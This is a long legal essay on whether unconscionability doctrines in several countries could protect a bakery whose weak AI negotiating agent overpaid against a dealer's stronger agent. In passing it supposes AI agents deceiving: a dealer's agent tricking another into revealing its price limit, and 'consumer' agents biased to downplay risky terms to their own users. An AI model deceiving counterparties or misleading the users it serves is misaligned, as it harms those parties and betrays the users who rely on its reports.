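There is little evidence on how often agents make such mistakes. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, mention CLAUDETTE, a 2019 research system that was trained on fifty consumer contracts and detected 80% of the potentially unfair clauses. Today's frontier models are far more capable, but the bakery was using a cheap model. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models signed loss-making contracts even when they were given the numbers.

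A judge could deal with this by asking what the stronger side did to make the term clear. The A & M court quoted with approval an Indiana decision under which a party who supplies a printed form should have to show that the other side knew of any unusual terms. Between two agents, this would take almost no effort. The dealer's agent could state the exit fee and the total cost of the service plan in one plain message, and the log would prove it. The log would also prove it if the bakery's agent asked about the fee and got an evasive answer.

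### Terms that no agent can change

Reading a contract perfectly doesn't help if the other side won't change it. Much automated trade runs through an API, the interface that lets one company's software use another's, and the API's owner sets the terms. FBT Gibbons points out that platforms usually post these terms without negotiating them and reserve the right to change them. A small merchant that has built its business around Amazon's interface for sellers probably can't bargain over the terms, and may be unable to leave without serious harm. Much like Graham, the rock promoter, its agent knows exactly what the contract contains but has to accept it.

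That is oppression in the legal sense, but often a mild form. Take-it-or-leave-it contracts are common and courts generally enforce them, as the California Supreme Court acknowledged in Fuentes. FBT Gibbons says that American judges take the problem less seriously when both sides are businesses, and are often reluctant to use unconscionability aggressively in commercial cases.

Two agents can also haggle over the price while the small print stays fixed. If the dealer's agent may discount the oven but has instructions to reject any change to the service plan, it is in the position of FMC's salesman. The bakery's lawyers could ask for the agent's instructions, whereas Abatti's lawyers had to establish the limits on the salesman's authority by questioning a witness.

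### Haggling that one side could hardly win

Suppose instead that the dealer's agent was free to reduce the exit fee. The bakery's agent asked for a lower one, but gave in after the two exchanged twenty messages. The agents did negotiate, but the bakery's agent may have had little chance of getting a lower fee because the dealer's agent ran on a much stronger model.

The dealer could cite the California Court of Appeal's *Chretian v. Donald L. Bren Co.* (1984). The court found neither oppression nor surprise, because Chretian was not offered the contract on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and had enough bargaining power to negotiate his pay. The bakery could reply with the Ninth Circuit's *Circuit City Stores, Inc. v. Mantor* (2003). Circuit City, an electronics chain, argued that the agreement was fair because it had given an employee, Paul Mantor, a form for opting out of its arbitration programme.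 But it had also insisted that he sign the agreement or lose his future at the company. The court held that a real chance to negotiate or refuse must be "something more than an empty choice", as quoted in the trade publication PLANSPONSOR.

Mantor had no real choice because his employer would have punished him for exercising the one he was offered, however skillfully he bargained. The bakery's agent failed because it bargained badly, and a better agent might have won concessions from the same opponent. The bakery's case is much closer to hard bargaining. In Project Deal, the higher prices that buyers with the weaker model paid likewise came from real bargaining and don't show that the buyers had no choice.

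Still, the number of messages alone wouldn't win the case for the dealer. The finding in Chretian rested on his power to negotiate, so a judge would have to ask whether anything the bakery's agent might have said could have changed the fee. If the dealer had forbidden any reduction and its agent discussed the fee only for show, the twenty messages gave the bakery no more real choice than the opt-out form gave Mantor. The bakery's ability to buy elsewhere would count against it, but perhaps not decisively. Abatti won despite having a rival bid, in a case where nobody had discussed the disputed clauses.

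None of these cases involved software. In most of them, bargaining power meant size, money or control over something the other side needed. Judge Wright's remark about education comes closest to covering a capability gap, since it allows a judge to consider how well a party could understand the deal. But the party here is the bakery, whose owner may understand contracts well and have chosen a cheap agent anyway. If the agents actually bargained over the exit fee, the claim of oppression will probably fail for that term.

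### Whether agents could restore the choice that forms removed

A more hopeful view is that negotiating agents will make many of these disputes unnecessary. Standard forms took away choice partly because reading them isn't worth the time. Pasquale and Carter cite one study in which about 0.2% of software buyers opened the licence agreement for at least a second, and another which estimated that reading privacy policies would take the average person forty minutes a day. An agent can read these terms with almost no effort from the user. Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, expect agents to make communication easier and so give consumers and businesses more options, provided that both sides adopt them and developers design them to work together.

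Pasquale and Carter share some of this hope, but they expect agents to refuse terms more than to negotiate them. A user could explain in a short interview which uses of personal data are unacceptable, and the agent would turn down any contract that included them. Firms write such terms with regulators and courts in mind, so they seldom alter them for one customer. But refusing is of little use if the customer then loses the service. Pasquale and Carter therefore suggest that the law could stop firms from cutting off existing customers who decline new terms.

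Pasquale and Carter are more worried about who will supply the agents. Companies that want people's data could build "consumer" agents, promote them heavily, and rank stricter competitors lower in the app stores they control. Such an agent might play down the risk when explaining a bad term. They compare this to search engines, which at first separated paid results from ordinary ones and gradually blurred the difference. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) also treats keeping agents aligned with their users as a central difficulty.

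If the oven dealer had supplied the bakery's agent, and that agent had described the exit fee as routine, the bakery would have a good argument that the dealer had concealed what the term meant. If an unrelated developer had biased the agent, the dealer would not have hidden the fee, and the bakery's complaint would be mainly against the developer.

Some of the bargains that concern Pasquale and Carter involve no oppression or surprise. In their example, a bank offers customers a small one-time discount for letting its app track what they do in other apps. An honest agent could explain the offer accurately, and a customer could sensibly accept. Once enough customers accept, the bank holds data worth far more than all the discounts combined. A court looking at how the deal was reached would still find little to object to, since each customer understood the offer and could have refused it.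 Pasquale and Carter would consider requiring firms to pay people at least 66% of the data's value, a figure they offer only as a starting point.

Firms may also rewrite their contracts in response to consumers' agents. Hoffman's *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* begins with a New York tenant who used ChatGPT to draft a letter accusing her landlord of raising the rent in retaliation for her complaints about broken laundry machines. She got the machines fixed. Hoffman thinks many such letters will lead firms to make the grounds for refusing a claim in consumer contracts vaguer, because a language model can readily find arguments against a clear exclusion, but a phrase like "reasonable wear and tear" depends on facts the consumer may not have. Hoffman also expects stricter and more numerous procedural conditions, with short deadlines for giving notice and more documents to supply.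 The paper quotes an insurance lawyer who observed that AI-drafted claims contain little or no reference to procedural rules.

Both changes would make surprise harder to prove. A ten-day deadline in plain words isn't hidden, even if an agent fails to see how easily its user will miss the deadline. A vague standard is just as visible, and its harshness may not appear until the firm applies it. Under section 2-302, however, courts consider the contract as it stood when the parties made it. Judges can still limit the effect of strict deadlines. A 1937 case cited in the official comment to section 2-302 involved a time limit for complaints about a shipment of ketchup. The court refused to apply the limit to defects that only a microscope could reveal.

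Hoffman's forecast rests on anecdotes and mostly concerns disputes after people sign. But firms already use AI on their side of those disputes. The insurer Allstate told the Wall Street Journal that AI now writes nearly all of the roughly 50,000 messages its claims staff send each day, with humans checking them.

Hoffman also predicts that courts and others who decide what a reasonable consumer would do will start to assume that the consumer had AI help. Someone who signed without it would then struggle to claim surprise at a clause that an AI agent would have flagged. Hoffman expects that most people without good tools will be already disadvantaged, even when the tools are cheap, because knowing which AI to trust is itself an advantage.

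## Substantive unconscionability and how one-sided a deal must be

The bakery must also prove substantive unconscionability, meaning that the agreed terms are too harsh to enforce. The standard is high. In *OTO, L.L.C. v. Kho*, Justice Corrigan (2019) lists phrases California judges have used for it, including "overly harsh" and "unduly oppressive", and contrasts them with "a simple old-fashioned bad bargain".

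The bakery could challenge the fee for leaving the service plan, the price of the oven, or both. The fee is easier to challenge because a judge can ask what it was for and whether the dealer accepted a similar burden. A price is too high only in comparison with some other price, and judges are reluctant to choose that other price themselves.

### Terms that bind only one side

The leading decision on one-sided terms is the California Supreme Court's *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services, Inc.* (2000). An employer required its employees to arbitrate their claims against it, but left itself free to sue them in court. The court required "a modicum of bilaterality", meaning that an employer that imposes arbitration on its staff must accept it too, at least for claims that arise from the same events. After the employment ended, the employer offered to make the duty mutual, but this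 didn't help because the court judged the contract as written.

A court can enforce a one-sided term if there is a good reason for it. If the dealer may cancel the service plan without a fee while the bakery must pay one, the bakery has an argument much like the employees'. The dealer could answer that it stocks parts and keeps a technician available throughout the plan, and that the fee covers its loss when a customer leaves early. A court would probably uphold a fee close to that loss, but the dealer would need another justification for one several times larger, and offering a discount after the bakery had sued wouldn't make that fee enforceable.

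Judges also consider a contract's terms together. If the bakery's agent accepted the fee in exchange for cheaper monthly servicing, the negotiation log would help the dealer defend the fee.

### Freezers at three times their value

A simple way to measure a high price is the price ratio, P/M, where P is the price paid and M is the market price. For the bakery it is 13,500/10,000, or 1.35.

The best-known American price case is Jones v. Star Credit Corp. (1969), in which a New York trial court held the sale of a home freezer unconscionable. The buyers, who lived on welfare, agreed to pay $900 after a salesman visited them in August 1965. Credit charges, insurance and sales tax raised the total to $1,234.80. Nobody disputed at trial that the freezer had a retail value of about $300 at most.

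The judge conceded that "deciding the issue is substantially easier than explaining it". The judge gave the most weight to the gap between $300 and $900, which might have been enough on its own, but warned against reducing the law to "a mathematical ratio formula". The seller also knew that the buyers had very little money, and the judge took the gap itself as a sign that the seller had knowingly taken advantage of them. The buyers had already paid more than $600, and the judge let them stop paying.

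Other courts ruled against sellers at similar prices. The *Jones* judge cited New York decisions about a vacuum cleaner sold by ITM and a refrigerator sold by Frostifresh. In *Toker v. Perl*, a New Jersey trial court refused to enforce another freezer sale. A later case involving the same dealer, *Toker v. Westerman*, describes that decision.

| Sale | Cash price | With credit and other charges | Compared with | Cash price as a multiple |
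|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, freezer | $900 | $1,234.80 | Retail value of about $300 | 3.0 |
| Toker v. Perl, refrigerator-freezer | $799.95 | not given | Value of at most $300 | at least 2.7 |
| Frostifresh, refrigerator-freezer | $900 | $1,145.88 | Seller's cost of $348 | 2.6 |
| ITM, vacuum cleaner | $749 | $920.52 | Seller's cost of $140 | 5.4 |

The last two multiples exaggerate the price ratio, because every shop has to charge more than it paid. According to Federal Trade Commission figures published in 1968 and quoted in the buyers' brief, *Pearson v. National Budgeting Systems, Inc. Respondents' Brief and Appendix*, goods in Washington that cost $100 wholesale sold for an average of $159 in general stores and $255 in stores serving poor neighbourhoods. At the general stores' markup, Frostifresh's $348 appliance would have sold for about $553, which gives an estimated price ratio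 of 1.6. At the markup in stores serving poor neighbourhoods, it would have sold for about $887.

If Washington's averages are a fair guide to New York, the $900 price was roughly normal for that kind of shop. The sale itself was more unusual because, according to the trial judgment in *Frostifresh Corp. v. Reynoso*, the buyers signed a contract entirely in English that nobody translated or explained to them. The appeal court agreed that the evidence supported a finding of unconscionability, but allowed the seller to recover its cost plus a reasonable profit.

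Most of these cases involved a fault of this kind besides the price. ITM ran a fraudulent scheme. In Toker v. Perl, the dealer had obtained the buyers' signatures by fraud. The appeal court relied only on that fraud and expressly gave no opinion on the price.

American Home Improvement v. MacIver, a New Hampshire case, is the best authority for the view that price alone can be enough to make a contract unconscionable. The homeowners agreed to pay $2,568.60 for windows, a door and painting, but interest and a salesman's commission made up $1,609.60 of that, leaving at most $959 for the work. A law review note, *Contracts--Consideration--Inadequacy of Consideration As a Factor in Determining Unconscionability* (1969), concludes that the court apparently treated the excessive price as sufficient. But the note adds that the seller had also broken a state law by failing to disclose the credit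 charges in full, so the court could have reached the same result without ruling on the price.

### Loans at 96%, 135% and 200%

Lenders can defend a high interest rate more easily than a shop can defend charging $900 for a freezer, because some borrowers never repay. As of 2018, only one California court was known to have found an interest rate unconscionable.

That decision, *Carboni v. Arrospide* (Presiding Justice White, 1991), concerned a loan that began in July 1988 as $4,000 at 200% a year, due in three months. The lender, a real estate broker, kept advancing money on the same terms until the principal reached $99,346. By the trial in March 1990, the debt was nearly $390,000.

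By the broker's own testimony, the rate was about ten times the going rate for similar loans. White compared this with Jones and Frostifresh, where the prices were only three or four times what the goods were worth. The broker argued that the loan was cheap for a short one because it carried no fees, but on the broker's own figures, an ordinary three-month loan of $4,000 would have cost about $600 plus paperwork, and this one cost $2,000. The trial judge thought that 200% might be tolerable for ninety days but not for a year and a half, and cut the rate to 24%. The court in White upheld that decision.

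The California Supreme Court's *De La Torre v. CashCall, Inc.* (2018) involved far more borrowers. CashCall advertised on television to people who needed money quickly. One of its main products was a 42-month loan of $2,600, first offered at 96% annual interest and later at 135%. With equal monthly payments, a borrower would repay about $9,100 at the lower rate and $12,400 at the higher one. The borrowers who sued did not claim that CashCall had hidden anything.

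A federal judge threw out the borrowers' claim, reasoning that a court could not find these rates unconscionable without deciding how high a rate could go, and that setting such limits was the legislature's job. California capped interest only on loans below $2,500. CashCall argued that because larger loans had no cap, the rates on them could not be challenged.

The California Supreme Court disagreed. A cap applies to every loan above a certain rate, whereas a finding of unconscionability concerns one rate in its circumstances. The court cited a Wisconsin decision that found a 294% rate unconscionable on the facts of the case, though not in itself. It also held that a price is not unconscionable merely because it exceeds cost or fair value. Judges must consider the reasons for the price, such as a high risk of default, and whether a competitive market set it. The court did not decide whether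 CashCall's rates were unconscionable, because the Ninth Circuit had referred only the question of whether they could be.

The oven dealer can't point to a risk of default if the bakery paid in full on delivery. It also doesn't cost more to supply an oven to a customer with a weak negotiating agent. The dealer would have to justify the extra $3,500 by saying that its agent bargained well. Since hard bargaining is lawful, a judge might well accept that, at least for a price ratio as low as 1.35.

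### The sliding scale

Most American courts require both procedural and substantive unconscionability. Some set a fixed minimum for each. According to *Sliding Scales of Justice?*, a history of the doctrine in the California Law Review, a growing majority use a sliding scale instead, so more of one makes up for less of the other. The idea came from John Spanogle, who noticed that older courts had cared less about how a contract was made when its terms were very harsh.

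In California, the sliding scale first appeared in A & M Produce, the case about the tomato-sorting machine. The judges remarked that the worse the surprise or the inequality of bargaining power, the less unreasonable a term had to be, but they did not decide the case on that basis. Nine years later, Carboni became the first California decision to depend on a sliding scale, but the court applied it in the opposite direction, letting harsh terms make up for a mild fault in the bargaining. The 200% rate was in plain view, so there was no surprise, but there was oppression because the borrower was distressed and had failed to find another lender. White held that even if this oppression was slight, the rate was severe enough to compensate. The Armendariz court later stated that the harsher the term, the less evidence of procedural unfairness a court needs, "and vice versa".

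*Sliding Scales of Justice?* finds that California judges repeated those words for years while still focusing on the terms. OTO v. Kho was the first case in which the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a contract mainly because of how it was made. Ken Kho had worked for three years as a technician at a Toyota dealership in Oakland when a junior employee brought documents to his workstation and waited for him to sign them. Kho signed them in three or four minutes without a chance to read them. He was paid by the piece, so time spent reading would have cut his pay.

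One of the documents moved wage claims from a quick, informal state hearing to arbitration with most of the formal procedure of a civil trial. After Kho left his job, the dealership walked out of the state hearing on his wage claim and demanded arbitration. The hearing officer awarded Kho $102,912 in unpaid wages and another $55,634 in damages, interest and penalties.

A lower court had found the signing process extraordinarily unfair but the terms acceptable, because the usual rules of civil procedure are supposed to be fair to both sides. Corrigan's majority opinion called the fairness of the terms a close question and held that when the process is this bad, "even a relatively low degree of substantive unconscionability may suffice".

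In dissent, Justice Chin asked what "relatively low" was relative to and how low would be enough. In his reading, "vice versa" means only that evidence about the process matters more as the terms become milder, and the minimum is still "a substantial degree of unfairness". He argued that the earlier decisions the majority cited had mentioned its view only in passing. He also feared that the ruling would threaten most arbitration clauses in employment contracts, since few employees are in a position to refuse them.

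*Sliding Scales of Justice?* defends the majority, arguing that people should have a real chance to understand what they are giving up, even when the terms might be acceptable to someone who had chosen them freely. It would also sometimes let a court act on a very bad process or very bad terms alone. Chin's worry has some force, because a doctrine that needed only a bad process would overlap heavily with duress and fraud, which have stricter tests. But the majority in *Kho* also found fault with the terms, because Kho gave up a cheap and simple procedure and got none of arbitration's usual savings in return.

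If the two agents haggled honestly over the oven, there is little procedural unfairness, and the bakery would need to show terms about as extreme as Carboni's. A long log of offers and counteroffers would also weaken the bakery's case. California's legislature declined to pass a law on unconscionability when it first considered one in the 1960s, partly because judges might undo contracts that the parties had "thoroughly negotiated".

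The bakery has a stronger case if the dealer's agent tricked its agent into revealing the $14,000 limit. A judge who follows Kho would then examine the price and the exit fee more closely, and might strike down a fee that would have survived after an honest negotiation. It is doubtful that the $13,500 price would be harsh enough. The price ratio in Frostifresh may have been only 1.6, but the buyers in that case couldn't read the contract, and the bakery's owner was willing to pay up to $14,000.

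### Legal systems that name a number

In De La Torre, the California Supreme Court traced unconscionability back to Roman law, which did set a numerical threshold. A ruling attributed to the emperor Diocletian in the sixth-century Code of Justinian allowed a person who had sold land for less than half its true price to get it back, unless the buyer chose to pay the difference. Medieval lawyers called this *laesio enormis* ("enormous harm") and extended it to buyers who had overpaid, but they disagreed about whether the threshold for buyers was one and a half times the just price or double.

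The rule survives in several civil codes, sometimes with a different fraction. Louisiana lets the seller of land cancel the sale if the price was below half the market value. In France, the price must have been below five-twelfths of the value. Neither rule protects buyers. Austria's civil code protects either party to most exchanges, including a buyer who pays more than double what the goods are worth, but businesses can agree to waive this protection.

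| Rule | Who can use it | Price ratio required |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, sales of land | Seller | Below 0.50 |
| France, sales of land | Seller | Below about 0.42 |
| Austria, most exchanges | Seller or buyer | Below 0.50 for a seller, above 2 for a buyer |

A fixed number is easy to apply once a court knows the market price, and it lets the parties predict the result, but it is also easy to avoid. CashCall's $2,600 loans were just large enough to escape California's interest caps. A dealer that knew the limit was double the market price could likewise tell its negotiating agent to stop at 1.95 times that price.

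German law considers both how unequal the exchange is and how the party who gained from it behaved. Section 138 of the Civil Code makes a contract void if one party exploited the other's predicament, inexperience, poor judgment or serious weakness of will to get something clearly out of proportion to what it gave. Because exploitation is hard to prove, courts also use the section's general ban on immoral contracts. When a price is roughly double the value, they presume that the party who gained acted reprehensibly, and that party must rebut the presumption. For consumer loans, the warning signs are a rate double the market rate or twelve percentage points above it.

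Whether the presumption applies depends on the setting. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice declined to apply it to an eBay auction in which a bidder won a phone, supposedly worth €24,000, for €782, because people who bid in auctions are entitled to hope for a bargain. That reasoning might extend to other markets in which software sets prices through open bidding, but a private negotiation between two agents over one oven looks more like an ordinary sale.

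The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, model rules that parties to cross-border deals can adopt, set no numerical threshold for how one-sided a deal must be. Article 3.2.7 lets a party set aside a contract or term that gave the other party an unjustified "excessive advantage". A court should consider whether the other party took unfair advantage of the first party's dependence, distress or urgent needs, or of its "improvidence, ignorance, inexperience or lack of bargaining skill".

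"Lack of bargaining skill" describes a capability gap better than any American test does, but a user would still have to show that a program's lack of skill counts as the user's own. The official commentary also requires an imbalance great enough to shock the conscience of a reasonable person, and an imbalance of 1.35 seems unlikely to meet that standard.

European Union law takes nearly the opposite approach to prices. The 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts lets courts strike down terms that create a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment, but it doesn't let them review the adequacy of a price stated in plain, intelligible language. Member states may give consumers more protection. The directive would not help the bakery, because the bakery is a business.

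Negotiating agents could make the directive less useful to consumers, because it covers only terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. A consumer who clicks "accept" on a harsh exit fee can challenge it, but one whose agent tried and failed to lower the same fee might not be able to. European courts would have to decide whether a hopeless negotiation by a weak agent gives the consumer any real influence over the term.

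### What each side gained

The price ratio doesn't show how the parties divided the benefit of the deal. The seller's surplus share does:

(P − s)/(b − s)

Here *s* and *b* are the seller's and buyer's reservation prices. The dealer's share was about 92%, so the deal looks almost completely one-sided on the second measure, though only moderately expensive on the first.

The measures can also rank two deals in opposite orders. Suppose another bakery would pay at most $10,000 for the oven and pays that. The dealer captures the whole surplus, but the price ratio is 1 and nobody would call the price unfair. Then suppose a hotel's oven fails on the morning of a wedding, and the hotel pays $30,000 for a replacement it values at $60,000. The price ratio is 3, the same as for the freezer in Jones, but the dealer gets only 42% of the surplus.

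Judges use something like the price ratio partly because they can find evidence for it. Catalogues, rival quotes and expert witnesses can establish a market price. Reservation prices are usually in people's heads, and once a dispute begins, each side has a reason to misstate its own. A seller's accounts may show what the goods cost, which gives a rough idea of *s*. The judges in Frostifresh knew the seller's cost, but they did not ask how much the buyers would have been willing to pay.

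In principle, too, a large share of the surplus should not by itself make a deal unconscionable. If hard bargaining is lawful, a party may keep what it wins, and a good bargainer wins a large share. Even a shop that charges fixed prices and treats its customers identically takes nearly all the surplus from some and very little from others.

Negotiating agents make the evidence easier to find. If the bakery told its agent to pay no more than $14,000 and the dealer told its agent to accept no less than $8,000, anyone with both sets of instructions can use the price to work out each side's share of the surplus. The result may still be wrong, because a cautious user might give an agent a stricter limit than their real one.

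The bakery's limit also caps the price ratio. An agent that obeys its instructions never pays more than *b*, so P/M can't exceed *b*/M, which is 14,000/10,000, or 1.4. Even if a stronger opponent took the whole surplus, the price would be far below double the market price. To reach a ratio of 2, the bakery would have to authorise its agent to spend $20,000 on a $10,000 oven. Few buyers would do that unless they were desperate, didn't know the market price or couldn't buy elsewhere, so the price cases mostly protect buyers in those positions.

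The ratio can also miss overpricing across a whole market. If most dealers used frontier models and most small buyers used cheap ones, $13,500 might become the market price of the oven. The bakery's price ratio would then fall to 1 even though it paid the same amount. De La Torre partly addresses this problem because it lets a judge consider whether a competitive market set the price. But someone would have to show that the whole market was distorted, which is much harder than producing three cheaper quotes.

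### Measured price gaps beside the legal thresholds

The price differences researchers have found between AI models are much smaller than those in cases where a challenge to the price succeeded. Project Deal's average effect on buyers corresponds to a price ratio of about 1.12, and even the raw gap between Haiku and Opus buyers facing Opus sellers corresponds to only 1.30. The 14.9-point spread in discounts that Zhu and colleagues found for their weakest buyer is similar in size.

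Individual items varied more. The lab-grown ruby sold for 1.86 times as much when the better model was selling it, and the broken bike for 1.71 times as much. These figures compare two sale prices for the same item, so they show the ratio of price to market value only if the lower price was the fair one. Even on that generous assumption, neither reaches the German or Austrian threshold of 2, let alone the multiple of 3 in Jones.

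Differences in surplus share look much larger than the corresponding differences in price. In Liang and Xu's wholesale negotiations, the seller's cost is 30 and the buyer's resale price is 60, so a seller with a surplus share of *σ* gets a unit price of 30 + 30*σ*, ignoring unsold stock. Qwen3-Max's 27% share corresponds to a price of about 38, and Gemini-3-Pro's 48% share to about 44. Gemini's share was almost 80% larger, but its price was only 17% higher. Even a seller that captured the whole surplus would charge only twice as much as one that captured none.

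A capability gap alone is therefore unlikely to produce an unconscionable price, at least among agents that respect their users' limits. The experiments do not rule out more one-sided results for unusual goods, or for terms such as exit fees, where there may be no market figure for comparison.

Extreme prices in automated trade are more likely to come from errors. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a failure on a cryptocurrency exchange caused trading software to complete 13 trades at about 250 times the market price. In *Hume v. United States* (1889), the United States Supreme Court called a price 35 times market value unconscionable on its face. Yet Singapore's Court of Appeal let the *Quoine* trades stand, and most of the judges rejected the exchange's argument of mistake. The exchange had not argued unconscionability.

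*Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) responds to that decision by proposing the American sliding scale as one way to deal with unfair contracts made by algorithms. A judge using it could give great weight to a price 250 times too high, even without clear proof of unfair bargaining. The proposal would help the bakery much less, because its price is only 35% above the market, so it would need strong evidence of a trick.

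## Special disadvantage and whether having the weaker AI counts

In Australia, England or Singapore, the bakery would first have to identify a serious weakness on its own side, because a complaint about the price or the exit fee would not be enough. English judges developed this doctrine, called unconscionable dealing, from the seventeenth century onwards to protect young heirs who sold their future inheritances too cheaply. Judges later extended it to people who were poor, ill or uneducated. The bakery would be asking the courts to add users whose negotiating agent is much less capable than the other side's.

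### The Amadios' guarantee

The leading Australian case began in March 1977, when Vincenzo Amadio's building company could no longer pay its debts. Vincenzo still looked rich, and had recently given a Christmas party for two or three thousand people. His bank helped him keep up that appearance by paying cheques to essential suppliers and refusing others. The bank wanted security for a larger overdraft, and Vincenzo offered his parents' property before asking them.

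Vincenzo Amadio's parents were 76 and 71. They had come from Italy more than forty years earlier, had little schooling and read English poorly. Vincenzo told them that they would be guaranteeing about $50,000 of his company's debts for six months. The bank's branch manager then brought the document to their home. When Vincenzo's father mentioned the six months, the manager told him there was no such limit. Nobody mentioned the amount, which was also unlimited. The company soon collapsed and the bank demanded $239,830.85.

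In 1983 the High Court of Australia released the parents from the guarantee. Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* reproduces the main opinions, including Justice Deane's test. Under that test, the weaker party must have been under a special disability that left no reasonable equality between the parties. The disability must also have been "sufficiently evident" to the stronger party to make it unfair to accept the weaker party's agreement. The stronger party must then prove that the deal was "fair, just and reasonable". If a weak negotiating agent counted as a special disability, and the dealer could see it, the dealer would have to justify the $13,500.

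Justice Mason explained that the word "special" excludes ordinary differences in bargaining power. The disadvantage must seriously affect a person's ability to judge their own best interests. Judges have never listed every such disadvantage, but the examples in an earlier High Court decision, Blomley v Ryan (1956), included poverty, sickness, age, drunkenness, illiteracy and "lack of assistance or explanation where assistance or explanation is necessary".

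Later decisions, notably Kakavas v Crown Melbourne (2013), made it harder to prove that the stronger party knew enough about the weaker party's disadvantage. Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson argue in *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On* that the High Court's newer language of "exploitation" and "predation" has narrowed the doctrine since 1983. They would also let courts act when the stronger party knew of the disadvantage and was merely careless about it.

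### England, Singapore and Canada

The usual English test comes from Alec Lobb (Garages) Ltd v Total Oil (1983). Peter Millett QC, who decided the case, reviewed the older decisions and found three features in almost all the cases where a court had intervened. One party was at a serious disadvantage through "poverty, or ignorance, or lack of advice, or otherwise". The other had exploited this in a morally culpable way. The deal was "not merely hard or improvident, but overreaching and oppressive". Millett added that a judge may infer the misconduct from the terms if there is no innocent explanation for them. The oven dealer has an innocent explanation, since its agent may simply have bargained well.

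The Singapore Court of Appeal (2018) quoted this passage in BOM v BOK and declined to follow it. The judges thought the English and Australian tests gave courts too much discretion, and that Amadio came "dangerously close" to a rule against unequal bargaining power. They started from a nineteenth-century English rule that protected sellers who were "poor and ignorant", and extended it to other physical, mental or emotional infirmities. The infirmity must be grave enough to have "acutely affected" the person's ability to look after their own interests. It must also have been, or ought to have been, evident to the other side. A very low price and a lack of independent advice are important evidence but no longer requirements.

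Scholars disagree about whether the Singapore rule is narrower than Australian law. Bigwood (2019), in *Knocking Down the Straw Man*, argues that the Amadio test is the narrower of the two, both as Deane worded it and as later courts have applied it. Burton Ong replies that Singapore's judges were rejecting only the breadth of Amadio's language, which was sensible when they had few local decisions to build on. Cheong and Zou cite five later decisions that applied the Singapore rule, and the claim failed in all five.

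Canada's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller (2020), where a majority held an arbitration clause unconscionable. David Heller delivered food in Ontario through Uber's app, earning C$400 to C$600 a week for forty to fifty hours of work. To use the app, he had to accept a standard contract that sent every dispute to arbitration under Dutch law. Starting an arbitration cost US$14,500, which the court treated as roughly a year of his income, and the contract did not mention the cost.

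The Canadian test requires inequality of bargaining power and an improvident bargain. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Of Canada Develops A Narrow Exception*, bargaining power is unequal when one party cannot adequately protect its own interests, and a bargain is improvident if it unduly advantages the stronger party or disadvantages the weaker one. The inequality can come from differences in wealth, knowledge or experience, or from terms too dense for one side to understand. The weaker party doesn't have to prove that the other knowingly took advantage.

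Two of the judges objected strongly, as the Harvard Law Review comment *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021) explains. Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but on public policy grounds, and warned that dropping the requirement of knowing exploitation would make commerce less certain. Justice Côté dissented and thought the majority had set the threshold for inequality "so low as to be practically meaningless" for standard contracts. The comment largely supports their objections.

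| Country and case | Weakness | Stronger party's conduct | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Amadio | A special disadvantage that seriously impairs a person's judgment of their own interests | Took unfair advantage of a disadvantage that was sufficiently evident | Stronger party must show that they were fair |
| England, Alec Lobb | A serious disadvantage, such as poverty, ignorance or lack of advice | Exploited it in a morally culpable way | Overreaching and oppressive |
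| Singapore, BOM v BOK | Poverty and ignorance, or another grave infirmity | Exploited an infirmity that was evident or should have been | Stronger party must show that they were fair |
| Canada, Heller | Inability to protect one's interests adequately, from any cause | No knowing exploitation needed | Improvident |

The bakery would probably do worst in Singapore, where a court would look for an infirmity in its owner, and best in Canada.

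### Bad judgment and weak bargaining

The High Court of Australia used Mason's distinction to decide a dispute about a fish and chip shop in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v CG Berbatis Holdings Pty Ltd* (2003). Mr and Mrs Roberts rented the shop and had a buyer willing to pay $65,500 for the business, but their lease was about to end and they had no right to renew it. The landlords agreed to a new lease only if the couple gave up their claims for past overcharging, which Mrs Roberts valued at about $50,000 but which turned out to be worth less than $3,000. The competition regulator argued that this was unconscionable under a statute that had adopted the judge-made doctrine.

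The regulator lost. Chief Justice Gleeson noted that the couple were business people with legal advice who had made a rational choice to save the sale. They could judge their own interests. Their problem was "a lack of ability to get their own way", and the law does not ordinarily give relief for that.

A negotiating agent can be weak in either respect. The bakery's agent may have identified $13,500 as a poor price but failed to negotiate a lower one, which would put the bakery in much the same position as Mr and Mrs Roberts. Or it may have been unable to identify the price as poor or to calculate the exit fee. That inability is closer to the weakness Mason described, and resembles the failure of the cheap models that signed loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment. Evidence that the dealer had the better model would not distinguish between the two weaknesses, so the bakery would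 need to show what its own agent got wrong.

Even then, the software made the mistake, and a judge would look at the owner, who can presumably assess the price of an oven. The bakery's best answer is in Amadio, where Mason traced the parents' disadvantage to their reliance on their son Vincenzo, who had misled them. A user who leaves the whole decision to an agent relies on it even more heavily than the Amadios relied on Vincenzo.

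The comparison is limited because the Amadios depended on their son largely due to their age, inexperience and poor English. A bakery owner who delegates to save time does so for a different reason. The comparison fits better when a user who can hardly read the language of the contract has an agent handle it, but that user might well qualify as specially disadvantaged without any argument about AI. The judges in Amadio also disagreed about reliance on an intermediary. Chief Justice Gibbs released the parents only because the bank had failed to disclose its unusual arrangements with the company. He thought the bank had not exploited their weaknesses, since it had left their son, who understood business, to explain the transaction to them.

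Gleeson's distinction would matter less to a Canadian judge, because being unable to protect one's interests can include bargaining badly. The majority's account of freedom of contract in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Supreme Court Reports* (2020) also helps the bakery. On that account, the case for enforcing a bargain is strongest when the parties really were the best judges of their own interests. That is doubtful when a user's agent closed the deal without the user judging any of it.

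But Heller could not negotiate, whereas the bakery's agent could bargain over the price. The majority also accepted that the involvement of sophisticated commercial parties can count in favour of a standard contract. Côté's objection is even stronger for negotiating agents, because two different models are rarely equally capable. If any capability gap satisfied the first part of the test, almost every deal between agents would depend on whether a judge thought its terms fair. As in America, the exit fee would be easier to challenge than the price.

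### The side with the better lawyer

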